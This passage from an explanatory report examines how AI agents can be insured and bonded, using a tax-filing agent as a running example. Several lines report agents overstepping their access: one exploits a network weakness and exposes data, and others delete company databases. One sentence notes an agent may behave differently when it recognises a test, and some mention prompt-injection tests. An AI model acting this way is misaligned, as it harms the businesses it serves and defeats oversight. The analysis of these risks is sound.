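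Few claims involving agents exist yet, so Trout and colleagues would estimate the probability by testing the agent on realistic tasks. These tests measure errors, but the insurer pays for claims. A good test of the tax agent would find an error rate of 1%. An insurer that put 1% into the formula and added the same loading would charge $65 a return. A competitor that knew only a fifth of errors lead to claims could charge $13 and win the customer. The insurer therefore has to multiply the tested error rate by *q*, which it can't learn by testing the agent.

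### What the insurer actually pays

A deductible is the part of each claim that the policyholder pays. If the tax provider accepts a deductible of $1,000, the insurer pays $4,000 on each of the 20 claims, and the premium falls to $10.40 a return. The provider also still has some direct financial reason to avoid errors, which reduces moral hazard. A limit is the most the insurer will pay for one loss or for the whole year.

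The effects of the deductible and the limit depend on what counts as one loss. Suppose the policy has a $1,000 deductible per loss, and the agent misreads a single rule and makes the same $5,000 error on 20 tax returns, and all the owners notice. If these are 20 losses, the provider pays 20 deductibles and the insurer pays $80,000. If they are one loss, the provider pays one deductible and the insurer pays $99,000, or $50,000 if the policy limits each loss to that amount.

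Aggregation clauses are supposed to settle whether related losses count as one event or several, but they can be very hard to apply. Trout and colleagues give the example of the attacks on the Twin Towers, where billions of dollars depended on whether there had been one event or two. For AI, they suggest that the policy specify what makes errors related, such as a shared faulty dataset.

An insurer can exclude whole categories of loss from a policy. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations (false or invented outputs), because one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of businesses. This exclusion would remove much of the cover the tax provider wanted. The policy would pay if the provider had given the agent bad instructions, but not if the agent misread a rule because of a fault in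 the model.

American courts generally require the policyholder to show that a loss falls within the policy, and the insurer to show that an exclusion applies. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell a model's hallucination from a mistake in how the business set up the agent. An insurer that cannot tell them apart may have to pay for losses it meant to exclude, so it has good reason to insist on detailed logs before selling the policy.

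### A better audit can ruin a good forecast

Suppose the insurer agrees to a premium of $13 a return before the tax authority introduces a new audit method that raises the surfacing rate from 20% to 60%. Expected claims rise to $30 a return, so the insurer loses $17 a return, or $170,000 over the year, before expenses. The agent's error rate has not changed, and the insurer may have estimated it perfectly.

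An annual limit of $150,000 would reduce the insurer's loss to $20,000. The provider would then owe the other $150,000 of claims itself, and customers would go unpaid if it didn't have the money.

The tax authority might also apply the new method to older returns. If that exposed another 40 errors from each of the previous two years, there would be 80 more claims, costing $400,000. Which insurer pays depends on the type of policy. An occurrence policy covers errors made during the policy year, whenever the claim arrives, so the earlier insurers would pay. A claims-made policy covers claims that arrive during the policy year, so the current insurer would pay for the old errors too, unless the policy excluded work done before a certain date. Professional liability policies are usually claims-made, so a provider that closes and stops paying premiums has no cover for errors that surface later,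 unless it has bought an extension.

At renewal, the insurer would charge $39 a return for the same agent. It could reduce the risk of another surprise by holding more capital or setting lower limits, but both make the cover less attractive.

### General and professional policies are excluding AI

Most business policies were written before agents existed and don't mention AI, so they may cover losses from it by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" cover that insurers discovered in their property and liability policies about twenty years ago. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies in March 2026. The insurers had not priced this exposure and, in many cases, had not measured it.

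Insurers have started to remove this cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for commercial general liability policies. One form, CG 40 47, excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The form defines generative AI as a model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code. This definition includes both agents and simple chatbots, although their risks are very different.

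The words "arising out of" may matter more than the definition. Courts have read them as requiring only a causal connection, according to The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026). For example, a building manager might use a chatbot to draft a maintenance schedule that leaves out a lift. If the lift later injures a visitor, the insurer could try to refuse the entire claim, even though several people could have noticed the omission.

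The ISO exclusion makes little difference to the tax provider, because general liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage. A missed deduction falls under professional liability insurance, or errors and omissions cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for this type of policy and for policies that protect company directors and people who manage money for others. It excludes claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, as quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. An accounting firm with this exclusion would have no cover for a return its agent prepared. It might also have to argue over whether the exclusion applies to a return that an employee prepared after asking a chatbot one question.

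Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed AI exclusions, though not every insurer has adopted such wording. Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved over 80% of the forms submitted. With a clear exclusion, the buyer at least knows where the gap in cover is. If a policy is silent on AI, a business may find out whether it is covered only after a loss, and perhaps after a lawsuit.

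### Cyber policies and the missing attacker

Cyber insurance covers costs such as ransom payments, restoring systems, and income lost while systems are down. Most policies pay only if there was a security event, such as a break-in or an employee stealing data. But an agent can cause the same damage using access that the company deliberately gave it.

Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security weaknesses. The agent exploits one of the weaknesses, moves through the company's systems and exposes confidential data. No outside hacker is involved, and the agent had permission to be in the network when it started. Karthik Ramakrishnan, the chief executive of Armilla, expects cyber policies to cover some losses caused by agents but thinks cases without a conventional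 attacker are harder. The deletion of PocketOS's databases is such a case, since nobody attacked the company.

The insurers MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policy wording. Claims Journal found that insurers are mostly clarifying how existing terms apply to AI instead of excluding it. QBE says that if AI leads to a conventional cyber incident, the cyber policy covers the losses. That helps when an agent gives a hacker access, but coverage for an agent's own mistakes is less certain.

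Some executives said insurers were discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply where an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber event. A business could then be left without cover if its cyber insurer classifies the loss as a professional error and its professional liability insurer refuses it because an AI was involved. The law firm Jones Day (2026) advises that cyber or property policies may still cover some business interruption involving AI, such as when a logistics platform fails and disrupts a supply chain.

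### Dedicated cover

Businesses can buy back some of the missing protection. One option is an endorsement, an addition to an existing policy, such as the generative AI endorsement AXA XL offers for its cyber cover. Another is a separate AI policy. Start-ups including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Armilla, Testudo and Vouch help insurers price these risks and provide dedicated cover. AIUC announced itself in July 2025, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*

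According to Trout and colleagues, separate policies cover failures such as hallucinations, leaked data, copyright infringement and damage to a company's reputation, with limits of up to $50 million. They describe these policies as expensive, hard to get and often narrow. A $50 million limit would be plenty for the tax provider, since it equals 10,000 claims of $5,000, but Trout and colleagues consider it ten to a hundred times too low for the largest businesses.

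For small buyers, a policy's wording probably matters more than its limit. A policy that covers "hallucinations" should pay when an agent invents a court case. It is less clear whether it covers an agent that overlooks a medical bill, because the agent has said nothing false about the bill. Cover for "underperformance" fits that mistake better, but someone then has to define and measure the expected performance, as in the insured performance warranties described earlier.

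### What an AIUC-1 certificate adds

Without claims data, an insurer might rely on a certificate. AIUC publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, first released in 2025 and revised every quarter. To get a certificate, a company must adopt specified safeguards and reach set scores in standardised tests, which evaluators repeat quarterly.

Other standards are less specific than AIUC-1, which prescribes particular technical measures against hallucinations and makes certification depend on outside tests. ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (not the Insurance Services Office), deals mainly with how a company manages AI and doesn't mention hallucinations. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework recommends ways to measure and reduce them but requires nothing. This comparison comes from Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for AIUC. They disclose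 the conflict of interest and list drawbacks of AIUC-1, such as its rigidity and the burden it places on companies.

A certificate can affect the price in several ways. The insurer spends less time investigating the applicant. It can estimate how often the agent fails from test results, and how bad a failure could be from red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. It may also offer a discount for better safeguards. Cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports. If the tax provider's insurer concluded from the tests that the error rate was 0.5% instead of 1%, and *q* stayed the same, the premium would fall from $13 to $6.50 a return.

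The insurer may also have grounds to refuse a claim if the provider's certificate has lapsed. This encourages providers to keep their safeguards running, but makes the cover less dependable for those that miss a deadline.

The tests can detect failures that evaluators know how to recognise, such as an agent revealing private data or following instructions hidden in a web page. AIUC-1 includes a groundedness filter, which checks whether an agent's statements are supported by its source documents. The filter could catch an invented medical bill, but it would be much less useful if the agent ignored a genuine one, because an omission doesn't add an unsupported statement.

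Evaluators could hide a deduction in a set of test documents and see whether the agent finds it, but distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 2% one takes about 1,600 checked returns, as calculated earlier. The agent might also behave differently when it recognises a test. AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models, so a supplier's update could change the agent between two quarterly tests.

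Even a perfect test would not measure how closely customers look at their returns, which affects the number of claims as much as the agent's accuracy does.

### Pricing each job from its trace

Traces, the records of what an agent did, could give insurers more detail than an occasional test. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called trace-economic underwriting. The insured unit is one job, defined by the customer, the task, the trace, the property at risk and the terms of the contract. The same command may be harmless in a test system and ruinous in a bank's payment system, so a single price for the agent would be wrong for most of its users.

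For an insurer to price an agent reliably, the agent must have a defined role, with a fixed type of task and limited permissions. Xu and colleagues prove that the number of past jobs needed for reliable pricing grows in proportion to the number of features that can vary between traces. A defined role keeps the number of features finite. They conclude that insurers can cover particular roles, but not a general-purpose agent.

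A program sorts the agent's actions into classes and gives each an irreversibility score, α, from 0 to 1. Reading a file scores 0, a completed financial transaction 0.9 and a permanent deletion 1. The program multiplies α by a weighted sum of four other scores: how much the action could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when in the job the action happened, and how clearly the logs would connect a loss to it. It combines the results into a risk score for the whole trace, giving extra weight to the riskiest actions, and converts that score into the probability of a claim, *p*.

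The expected payment for a job is:

*L* = *p* × *v* × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)]

*S* is the size of the loss, *D* the deductible and *C* the limit. The expression in square brackets is the loss minus the deductible, but never less than zero or more than the limit. E means the average over possible losses. The customer bears a share ρ (rho) of the insured amount, and *v* is an estimate of how well the trace would support a claim that the agent caused the loss.

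For a tax return with a 1% chance of a $5,000 error, no deductible, no customer share and a high limit, the formula gives $50 if *v* is 1 and the correct figure of $10 only if *v* is 0.2. So *v* partly stands in for the surfacing rate, but Xu and colleagues calculate it from the agent's actions. It reflects whether someone could trace a loss to the agent, not whether anyone would notice the loss.

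The premium is:

*P* = (1 + θ) × E[*L*] + λ × CVaR₉₅(*L*)

θ (theta) is an ordinary percentage loading. CVaR₉₅, the conditional value at risk, is the average payment in the worst 5% of cases, and λ (lambda) sets how much of it the insurer adds to the price.

In one example, an agent repairs a program that reads dates and then runs a change on a live database without a trial run. Its first six steps only read, and add nothing to the risk score. The database change raises the estimated probability of a loss from 5.9% to 22.6%, and the estimate is 22.1% at the end of the job. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and the average loss in the worst cases is about $18,327. With θ at 5%, λ at 0.3 and a $50 administration fee, the premium is $12,324, or 42% of the amount at stake. Few customers would pay that for one job. The alert just before the database change is more useful than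 the premium, because a person could still stop the change.

### How strong the results are

Xu and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic portfolio of 25,000 jobs. When every customer of the same product paid the same premium, the average pricing error was about $17,700 a job. Pricing from traces reduced it to $569. In the simulation, the flat premium also caused the adverse selection described earlier. Low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a job, so they left, and the remaining pool became riskier and more expensive.

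The improvement comes largely from how the test was designed. The simulation first chose each job's probability of failure and then generated the trace from it with some random noise, so the trace was bound to contain the information the pricing method needed. The method could also use the full trace of the job it was pricing, which an insurer quoting in advance wouldn't have.

The method did much worse on real traces. On 5,000 traces of coding agents, it scored 0.637 at ranking failed jobs above successful ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A neural network trained on the sequence of tools the agents used scored 0.676, so the weak result isn't only due to the method's simplicity. Both scores are for predicting whether the agent failed at its task, which is different from predicting whether it caused an insured loss.

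The largest practical benefit came from stopping jobs for review. On 1,000 real coding traces, a rule that sent the riskiest 18.8% of jobs for review or to a sandbox cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to $3,069. A simpler rule that intervened whenever an agent used a dangerous type of tool affected 25.7% of jobs and left that average at $5,018. More accurate premiums alone did not change these losses, because they only changed who paid. The 72% is calculated from assumptions about the losses and how much of them a review would prevent, not from measured damage.

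All the loss figures come from written rules. Xu and colleagues based these rules on public incidents and assumptions because no large set of paid claims for AI agents exists yet. A second expert reviewed the labels the rules produced for 300 traces and accepted 295 unchanged. This is good evidence that the rules are understandable and were applied sensibly, but weaker evidence that the dollar amounts are right. In the same audit, reviewers fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 53.7% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest.

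Even with accurate loss amounts, a price based on the agent's actions would not reflect hidden errors. When the tax agent reads a medical bill and then leaves out the deduction, the reading step in the trace scores 0. Filing the return scores high because it is hard to undo, but it scores the same with or without the deduction. Two returns with identical actions would get the same price even if one of them cost the customer $5,000.

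Xu and colleagues expect future claims data to replace their rules. That would make the amounts more realistic, but an error that nobody notices produces no claim, so its cost would appear in the data as zero. An insurer that trained its pricing on this data could become very good at predicting losses from omitted salaries and still learn nothing about losses from missed deductions.

The same problem affects decisions about when to check. Under the method, a review is worthwhile if it is expected to save more in claims than it costs. In the earlier example of returns with a 5.2% error rate, an $80 check prevents $260 of expected losses. But at a surfacing rate of 20%, the check would save the insurer only $52 in claims, so the insurer would skip it.

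### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Some researchers hope that insurers will act as private regulators as well as pay claims. Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that they can do this by refusing reckless customers, charging less for safer practices and monitoring policyholders. He works at AIUC, although he completed the research before joining. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes a similar case. Its contributors include people from AIUC, several insurers and the research institute GovAI.

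An insurer with many customers may pay for improvements that no single customer would. Suppose it covers ten companies like the tax provider, and a shared set of test cases costing $300,000 a year would halve their error rates. Each provider would save only $50,000 in surfaced claims, so none would buy the test cases alone. The insurer would save $500,000 across all ten, at least until competition forced its premiums down.

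Insurers have helped improve safety before. Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the fire risks of electrical equipment, and its mark became a common condition for insurance. In anaesthesia, insurers and doctors pooled data on malpractice claims, used it to develop safer practices, and cut premiums by 15% to 25% for those who adopted them. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better equipment and training also contributed. More importantly for AI agents, these insurers had plenty of failures to learn from, because a burned building or a death during surgery is hard to overlook.

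The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff are more pessimistic. In an article that Trout was replying to, they argued that liability insurers probably won't price AI cover in a way that encourages companies to reduce the risks. Sceptics also point to moral hazard.

The tax example partly supports both sides. If the insurer can observe the error rate and adjusts the premium fully, the $15 fix saves the provider $6.50 a return at a surfacing rate of 20%, compared with $5 without insurance, because the loading shrinks too. The fix becomes worthwhile once *q* passes about 46%, compared with 60% for an uninsured provider. But if the insurer can't tell whether the provider has made the fix and charges $13 either way, the provider saves nothing at any surfacing rate.

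Trout replies that even crude pricing is useful, because premiums rise with activity and so discourage companies from taking on too much risk. This is true, but the tax provider would pay only $13 for each additional return that causes $50 of expected loss, and it would have no extra reason to make those returns more accurate.

Cyber insurance has the closest track record, and it is mixed. Trout and colleagues report that the quarter of large cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) averaged 29%. When ransomware attacks surged in 2020, the gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. They take this as evidence that insurers can reduce claims by choosing customers carefully and helping them with security.

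But an insurer can also lower its loss ratio by charging more, covering less or choosing customers who were already safe. The tax insurer has an expected loss ratio of 77% ($10 of claims for $13 of premium). If the surfacing rate fell from 20% to 10%, the ratio would fall to 38% without any improvement in the tax returns.

A survey of German businesses gives somewhat better evidence that insurance improves security. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70% among insured companies and by about 250% across the economy. But companies that buy insurance may simply take security more seriously than others. Most scholars doubt that cyber insurers have improved security much, and the prospect of an insured ransom may attract criminals. Competition has also weakened insurers' demands. Before the ransomware surge, many could have required multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity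 at login, but they risked losing customers to more lenient insurers.

Cyber insurers can also profit from keeping failures quiet. Trout writes that after some incidents, lawyers supplied by the insurer have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This lowers the cost of lawsuits but leaves the policyholder less able to prevent the next break-in. An insurer of AI agents would have a similar incentive, because it pays less when fewer errors are discovered.

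Trout thinks only public policy can fix this, and he gives breach notification laws as a successful example. Once companies had to disclose data breaches, they and their insurers had less to gain from hiding them. A similar law for tax agents could require a provider that discovers an error to tell every customer it may have affected. Premiums would rise as more errors surfaced, and the $15 fix would become more attractive. But the provider could avoid the duty by never looking for errors, so the law would also have to require it to check a random sample of its work.

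## Bonds and escrow: money put up before the work starts

Under a liability rule, a warranty or an insurance policy, a customer who finds an error has to collect from whoever holds the money. By then the provider may have closed, or the insurer may dispute the claim. With a bond or escrow, the money is out of the provider's hands before the agent starts work. This makes payment much more certain, but someone still has to establish that the work failed.

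### Escrow, cash bonds and surety bonds

Escrow holds back the customer's payment, so a customer of the tax agent can't lose the $100 fee to a provider that never delivers a return. But the customer can't get back more than the fee from escrow, so it is little help with a $5,000 error. The provider will also usually have had its fee for a year or more by the time anyone discovers a missed deduction.

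A cash bond, also called a stake or collateral, is the provider's own money and can be far larger than the price of the job. The customer can collect up to the amount of the bond even if the provider is insolvent or refuses to pay. The bond also gives the provider something to lose, which partly solves the problem of the judgment-proof company.

With a surety bond, a third party, the surety, charges a fee to guarantee the payment. This resembles insurance, except that the surety can demand its money back from the provider after paying a claim. The provider therefore still has a reason to be careful, as long as it can repay. If it can't, the customer still gets paid but the deterrent is gone, so sureties examine the provider's finances first and may ask for collateral.

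Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Trust* that builders and government contractors commonly post performance bonds. A bond on a bridge is fairly easy to enforce because an engineer can inspect the bridge. California also requires a $5,000 surety bond from paid tax preparers who aren't accountants, lawyers or otherwise exempt. In the tax example, that amount would compensate one customer for one error.

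### How large the bond must be

Suppose the provider forfeits a bond, *B*, whenever an error surfaces in a return. If it takes care, its error rate is *e*₀. If it takes a shortcut, it saves an amount *g* on each return, and the error rate rises to *e*₁. The shortcut increases the chance of forfeiting the bond by *q* × (*e*₁ − *e*₀), where *q* is the surfacing rate. Taking care is at least as profitable as the shortcut if:

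*B* ≥ *g* / [*q* × (*e*₁ − *e*₀)]

To deter a shortcut, the bond must be at least the gain from taking it divided by the added chance of forfeiture. Skipping the $15 fix saves $15 a return and raises the error rate from 0.5% to 1%. If 20% of errors surface, skipping the fix raises the chance of forfeiture by 0.1 percentage points, so the bond must be at least $15,000 for a $100 job. A provider that had to secure all 10,000 returns separately would need $150 million in bonds on annual revenue of $1 million. For missed deductions, which surfaced 2% of the time in an earlier example, the bond would be $150,000 a return.

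Only the added chance counts, because a careful provider also makes errors. Even with the fix, ten errors surface each year and cost the provider $150,000 in forfeited bonds, so it has to add $15 to the price of each return.

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) applies the same reasoning to strangers who rent out their computers to run AI models. Random spot checks provide the chance of catching a cheat. A checker can rerun the job, though two honest runs on different hardware may not match exactly. In *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing markets of autonomous agents, the estimated chance of catching an agent that manipulates timings ranges from about zero to over 90%, depending on how closely others check the work. When the chance is close to zero, no provider could post a large enough bond.

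The provider doesn't need $150 million, because it will forfeit only a few of the bonds. Even with the shortcut, about 20 errors surface from a year's returns. A shared pool of $525,000 could pay for 35 errors, which would be enough in almost every year if errors occur independently.

But a shared pool becomes a weaker deterrent as it pays out. After 30 forfeitures only $75,000 is left, and a provider that doesn't have to refill the pool has little reason to be careful with the remaining returns. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) addresses a similar problem among companies that run AI models for others, where the penalty for cheating would otherwise shrink with the company's stake. It proposes taking a larger share of the stake from companies whose audit records make cheating more likely.

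### What it costs to lock money up

The money has to stay in place long enough for errors to be found, which could take three years for a tax return. If tying up money costs the provider 8% a year, a separate $15,000 bond costs $3,600 over those three years, or 36 times the price of the return. The shared pool costs $126,000 for each year's returns, or $12.60 a return.

Even $12.60 is too much in this example, because it exceeds the fix's net gain of $10 a return. Paying interest on the deposit would reduce the cost. A surety might too, since it can back many providers with the same capital. At a fee of 2% of the pool a year, its guarantee would cost $3.15 a return.

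The provider could also post a larger bond for a shorter time. Suppose half of the errors that ever surface are found in the first year. A one-year bond would have to be $30,000 instead of $15,000, but it would tie up less money overall than $15,000 for three years. Customers who discovered errors in the second or third year would get nothing from it.

### A currency exchange under the Agentic Risk Standard

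Hua, Peng and colleagues propose the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for who holds the money at each stage of an agent's job. It separates the fee from the principal, which is any customer money the agent must control to do the job. The fee always goes into escrow. The customer can also pay an underwriter to cover the principal.

In their example, a man called Andy has an assistant agent hire a second agent to exchange 10 US dollars for Canadian dollars by a deadline:

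1. The two sides negotiate a $2 fee and sign terms that define success.
2. The assistant places the $2 in escrow.
3. An underwriter assesses the job. It asks Andy for a premium of 20 cents and the second agent's side for $1 in collateral.
4. Once both have paid and Andy's side has approved, the system releases the $10.
5. The second agent makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
6. An evaluator compares the receipt with the signed terms and decides whether the job passed.

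If it passed, the provider receives the fee and gets its collateral back. If the $10 has disappeared and the policy covers all of it, the provider loses its $1, the underwriter pays the other $9, and Andy gets his fee back. At that premium, the underwriter loses money if this happens in more than about 2.2% of jobs (20 cents divided by $9). If the provider refuses to post collateral, Andy can still go ahead, but he bears the whole risk.

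The evaluator's task is easy here because a bank receipt shows how much money went where and when. Tax filing is harder to evaluate. Hua, Peng and colleagues class it as a job that needs only escrow, because the agent doesn't have to control the customer's money before anyone can judge the result. They treat the fee as the most the customer can lose, although they warn that a filing error can lead to penalties, audits and legal disputes. An accountant charges $80 to look for a missed deduction. If the agent missed one worth $5,000, the customer would get back at most $100, and only if the evaluator found the error before releasing the fee.

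A simulation tested the underwriting rules on 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%, raising the underwriter's loading from zero to 100% of its expected loss.

| Loading | Jobs whose users chose cover | Reduction in users' average loss | Underwriter's final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.6% | 61% | −1,412 |
| 100% | 12.6% | 24% | positive |

The percentage reductions don't account for the premiums users paid, so users' net gains were smaller. The negative balance at zero loading was probably bad luck, since a premium equal to the expected loss breaks even on average, but an underwriter needs a margin to survive bad luck. An underwriter that missed every sign of risk did far worse. It charged so little that 82% of users chose cover, and it lost 67,483.

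Collateral also prevented some failures, a benefit that doesn't require anyone to pay a claim. In the runs with different loadings, between 12% and 23% of failures were avoided, partly because providers refused to post collateral for risky jobs and users then cancelled those jobs. But the simulation revealed the true outcome of every job, so it can't show how the standard would perform when most errors stay hidden.

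### Promises a program can check

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues replace the evaluator's judgement with fixed rules in a system called verifiable agent insurance. The provider deposits money to back specific promises about what its agent will not do. Despite the system's name, nobody pools risks or sets a premium.

For example, the provider of an email assistant might promise that the assistant will write only to people on an approved list. The provider deposits 1 ether, a digital currency, and sets a payout of 0.1 ether for each proven violation. The deposit sits in a smart contract, a program that releases money automatically. The program runs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single company can alter, so the provider can't quietly change the promise.

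As the assistant works, software records each action, signs the record and sends the user a short code computed from it. If anyone changes the record, it no longer matches the code. A user who notices an email to a stranger files a challenge and puts up a small bond. The provider then has three days to send the full trace to an independent verifier, whose program checks the recipients against the list. If the program finds a violation, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back; otherwise, the provider keeps the bond. The user also wins if the trace is missing or altered, so the provider gains nothing by losing the evidence.

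Other promises can cover actions that need permission, the scope of the agent's work, payments and the number of actions. A promise not to delete anything without permission could have applied when Replit's agent wiped a database, if Replit had classed the agent's database tool as destructive. The system is less effective for general commands typed into a computer, because it can check that the user approved the exact command but not what the command did.

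Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues tested the system on three sets of agent tasks. It detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained any. After they changed two of the test systems to record approvals and other details in a structured form, detection rose to 79.8%. The system raised false alarms in 6.7% of the runs without violations before the change and 7.4% after it. At 6.7%, a provider with 10,000 sessions without violations would owe about 670 undeserved payouts if every customer filed a claim. In one false alarm, a user had asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and had included her address in the request, but the address wasn't on the structured list.

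Detection rates varied widely between tasks. The rate was 93% for simulated attacks in which someone tricked the agent into a specific action, such as sending money to the attacker. For customer service at an airline and a shop, it was 18% with the original records and 60% with the better ones. In 81 of the runs the system still missed, it would have had to judge whether the agent had made up what it told the customer. It can't do that because it only applies fixed rules to structured records.

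The percentages also depend on the labels three language models gave the customer service and office runs. Their majority verdict on whether a run contained a violation matched that of human reviewers in 51 of 60 sampled runs. More importantly, the percentages count only violations of written rules, and an agent can make mistakes without breaking a written rule. A tax provider could promise in this form that its agent will never file a return without the customer's approval, but not that the agent will claim every deduction the customer is entitled to, because no program can work that out from the trace.

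Users normally have to file a challenge within 30 days of the end of a session. That is long enough to notice a misdirected email, but many tax errors take more than a year to discover.

### Repair first, then pay for what is left

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) divides an agent's actions by what can be done about the damage. Reversible actions, such as overwriting a file that has saved versions, need no payment because software can undo them. Compensable actions cause damage that someone can partly repair and then measure. Excluded actions, such as leaking private data or sending money that nobody can recall, could cause losses with no clear limit, so the paper's system, Recourse, doesn't cover them. A person should approve those actions beforehand.

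Suppose an agent has permission to delete old rows from a customer's database and deletes too many. Before the job, its provider registered a contract that names the database, the backup to use and a payment for each lost row and each minute of downtime, up to $1,000. The provider also posted a bond of $10,000, enough for ten maximum claims. After the deletion, software records what the agent changed, restores the backup and records what is still missing. The customer claims for the remaining loss, and if nobody disputes the claim within a set period, the bond pays it.

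How a claim is settled depends on who signed the records, called receipts. Settlement can be automatic if the company that hosts the database signed the receipt, or if anyone can reproduce the receipt from public data. If the only receipt comes from the provider's own software, the claim goes to an arbitrator. In the experiments, all the receipts from working databases and code stores were of this weaker kind, because the researchers controlled the test systems.

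Anyone can dispute an inflated claim. The claimant puts up a bond, *b*, and the challenger puts up γ (gamma) times as much. If *p* is the chance that the challenge succeeds and *c* is the cost of inspecting the claim, the challenger gains on average when:

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × γ × *b* − *c* > 0

So *p* must exceed (γ + *c*/*b*) / (1 + γ). If both bonds are $1,000 and an inspection costs $80, a challenge is worthwhile when its chance of success exceeds 54%. If both are $100, the chance must exceed 90%, so few people would dispute small claims.

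In simulated database work, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by 49.8%, give or take 12.6 percentage points, compared with permission checks and local repairs alone. Much of this reduction came from blocking the agent's actions. In one set of runs, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Bond payments covered 1,198 units of the difference, and Recourse prevented the other 1,332 by blocking some of the riskier actions.

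An ordinary escrow company using the same payment rule reduced losses by exactly the same amount, so the blockchain itself didn't make them smaller. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a blockchain helps when the parties don't trust any one company to hold the money. They calculate that an undisputed claim would cost $278 on one network, assuming high transaction prices. But using a blockchain doesn't have to be expensive. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues paid about half a cent to file a challenge on the same network.

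The table applies the three designs to the tax agent.

| Design | What triggers a payment | A failure it could cover | A missed $5,000 deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Risk Standard | An evaluator's verdict | The agent never delivers the return | The $100 fee at most, if the evaluator finds the error |
| Verifiable agent insurance | A fixed rule applied to the trace | The agent files without approval | Nothing |
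| Recourse | Receipts for the damage and the repair, or an arbitrator's ruling | The agent deletes a client's files | Possibly something, if the customer notices and can prove it |

Recourse comes closest. If the customer corrects the return in time and the tax authority pays the missing refund, its notice is excellent evidence of the error, but by then the customer has recovered most of the loss. After the deadline, the tax authority no longer issues such a notice.

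### Work that stands unless someone objects

Some systems don't check work unless somebody disputes it. Truebit, an early example, lets a blockchain send large calculations to outside computers. Truebit accepts an answer if nobody challenges it in time, and the operator of a computer that gave a wrong answer loses their deposit. Ordinary jobs are therefore inexpensive, and in theory one honest challenger is enough to expose a false result.

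*Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) extends the idea to almost any task an agent might do. The agent's side posts a bond and publishes the result with supporting evidence. Anyone can then put up money to challenge it, and a verifier rules on the dispute. The verifier also has a bond at stake, since someone can challenge the ruling before a new verifier. This repeats until a ruling goes unchallenged.

Shi and Joo require the bond to exceed *F*/*P*ₑ, where *F* is the cost of challenging a result and *P*ₑ is the estimated chance that it contains an error. If checking a return costs $80 and the estimated chance of an error is 1%, the bond would have to exceed $8,000. They conclude that a bond this large makes honest work the only rational choice.

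That conclusion doesn't follow, because the formula leaves out what the provider gains by cheating. Suppose a check costs only $1. The formula then gives a bond of just over $100, and challengers would check every return. But the provider would still skip the fix, which saves $15 a return. Skipping it adds only half a percentage point to the error rate, or an extra 50 cents a return in forfeited bonds. To deter this, the bond would have to be $3,000, even with every return checked.

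Challengers face the verifier's dilemma, which is that looking for errors doesn't pay when errors are rare. Suppose missed deductions surface only when a challenger spends $80 to check the return, and a challenger who finds one wins the $15,000 bond. At an error rate of 1%, a check brings in $150 on average, so challengers look. Once the provider makes the fix and the rate falls to 0.5%, a check brings in only $75, so they stop, and the provider can then drop the fix without anyone noticing.

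In theory, the two sides could settle into a balance in which the provider skips the fix on about 7% of returns and challengers check about 20%. Those checks would cost an average of $16 per return sold, more than the $10 net gain from the fix. A bond above $16,000 would make it profitable to check even careful work, but challengers would then check every return, at a cost of $800,000 a year.

One solution is to pay people to check the work even if they find no errors. *EigenAI* (2026), a system for checking that a computer ran an AI model correctly, includes "light audits" in which a few randomly chosen machines repeat a job for small rewards, which can come from users' fees. Shi and Joo similarly suggest subsidising challengers where nobody expects errors. This works like the random tax audits described earlier, and the bond ensures that the provider can pay the penalty.

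A paid auditor can be lazy too. If 1% of returns contain errors, an auditor who approves every return without reading it is right 99% of the time. Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner, who designed Truebit, proposed planting wrong answers from time to time and paying a large prize for catching them. A tax provider's auditor could likewise receive copies of returns with known mistakes. This would keep the auditor alert to the kinds of mistake someone had thought to plant.

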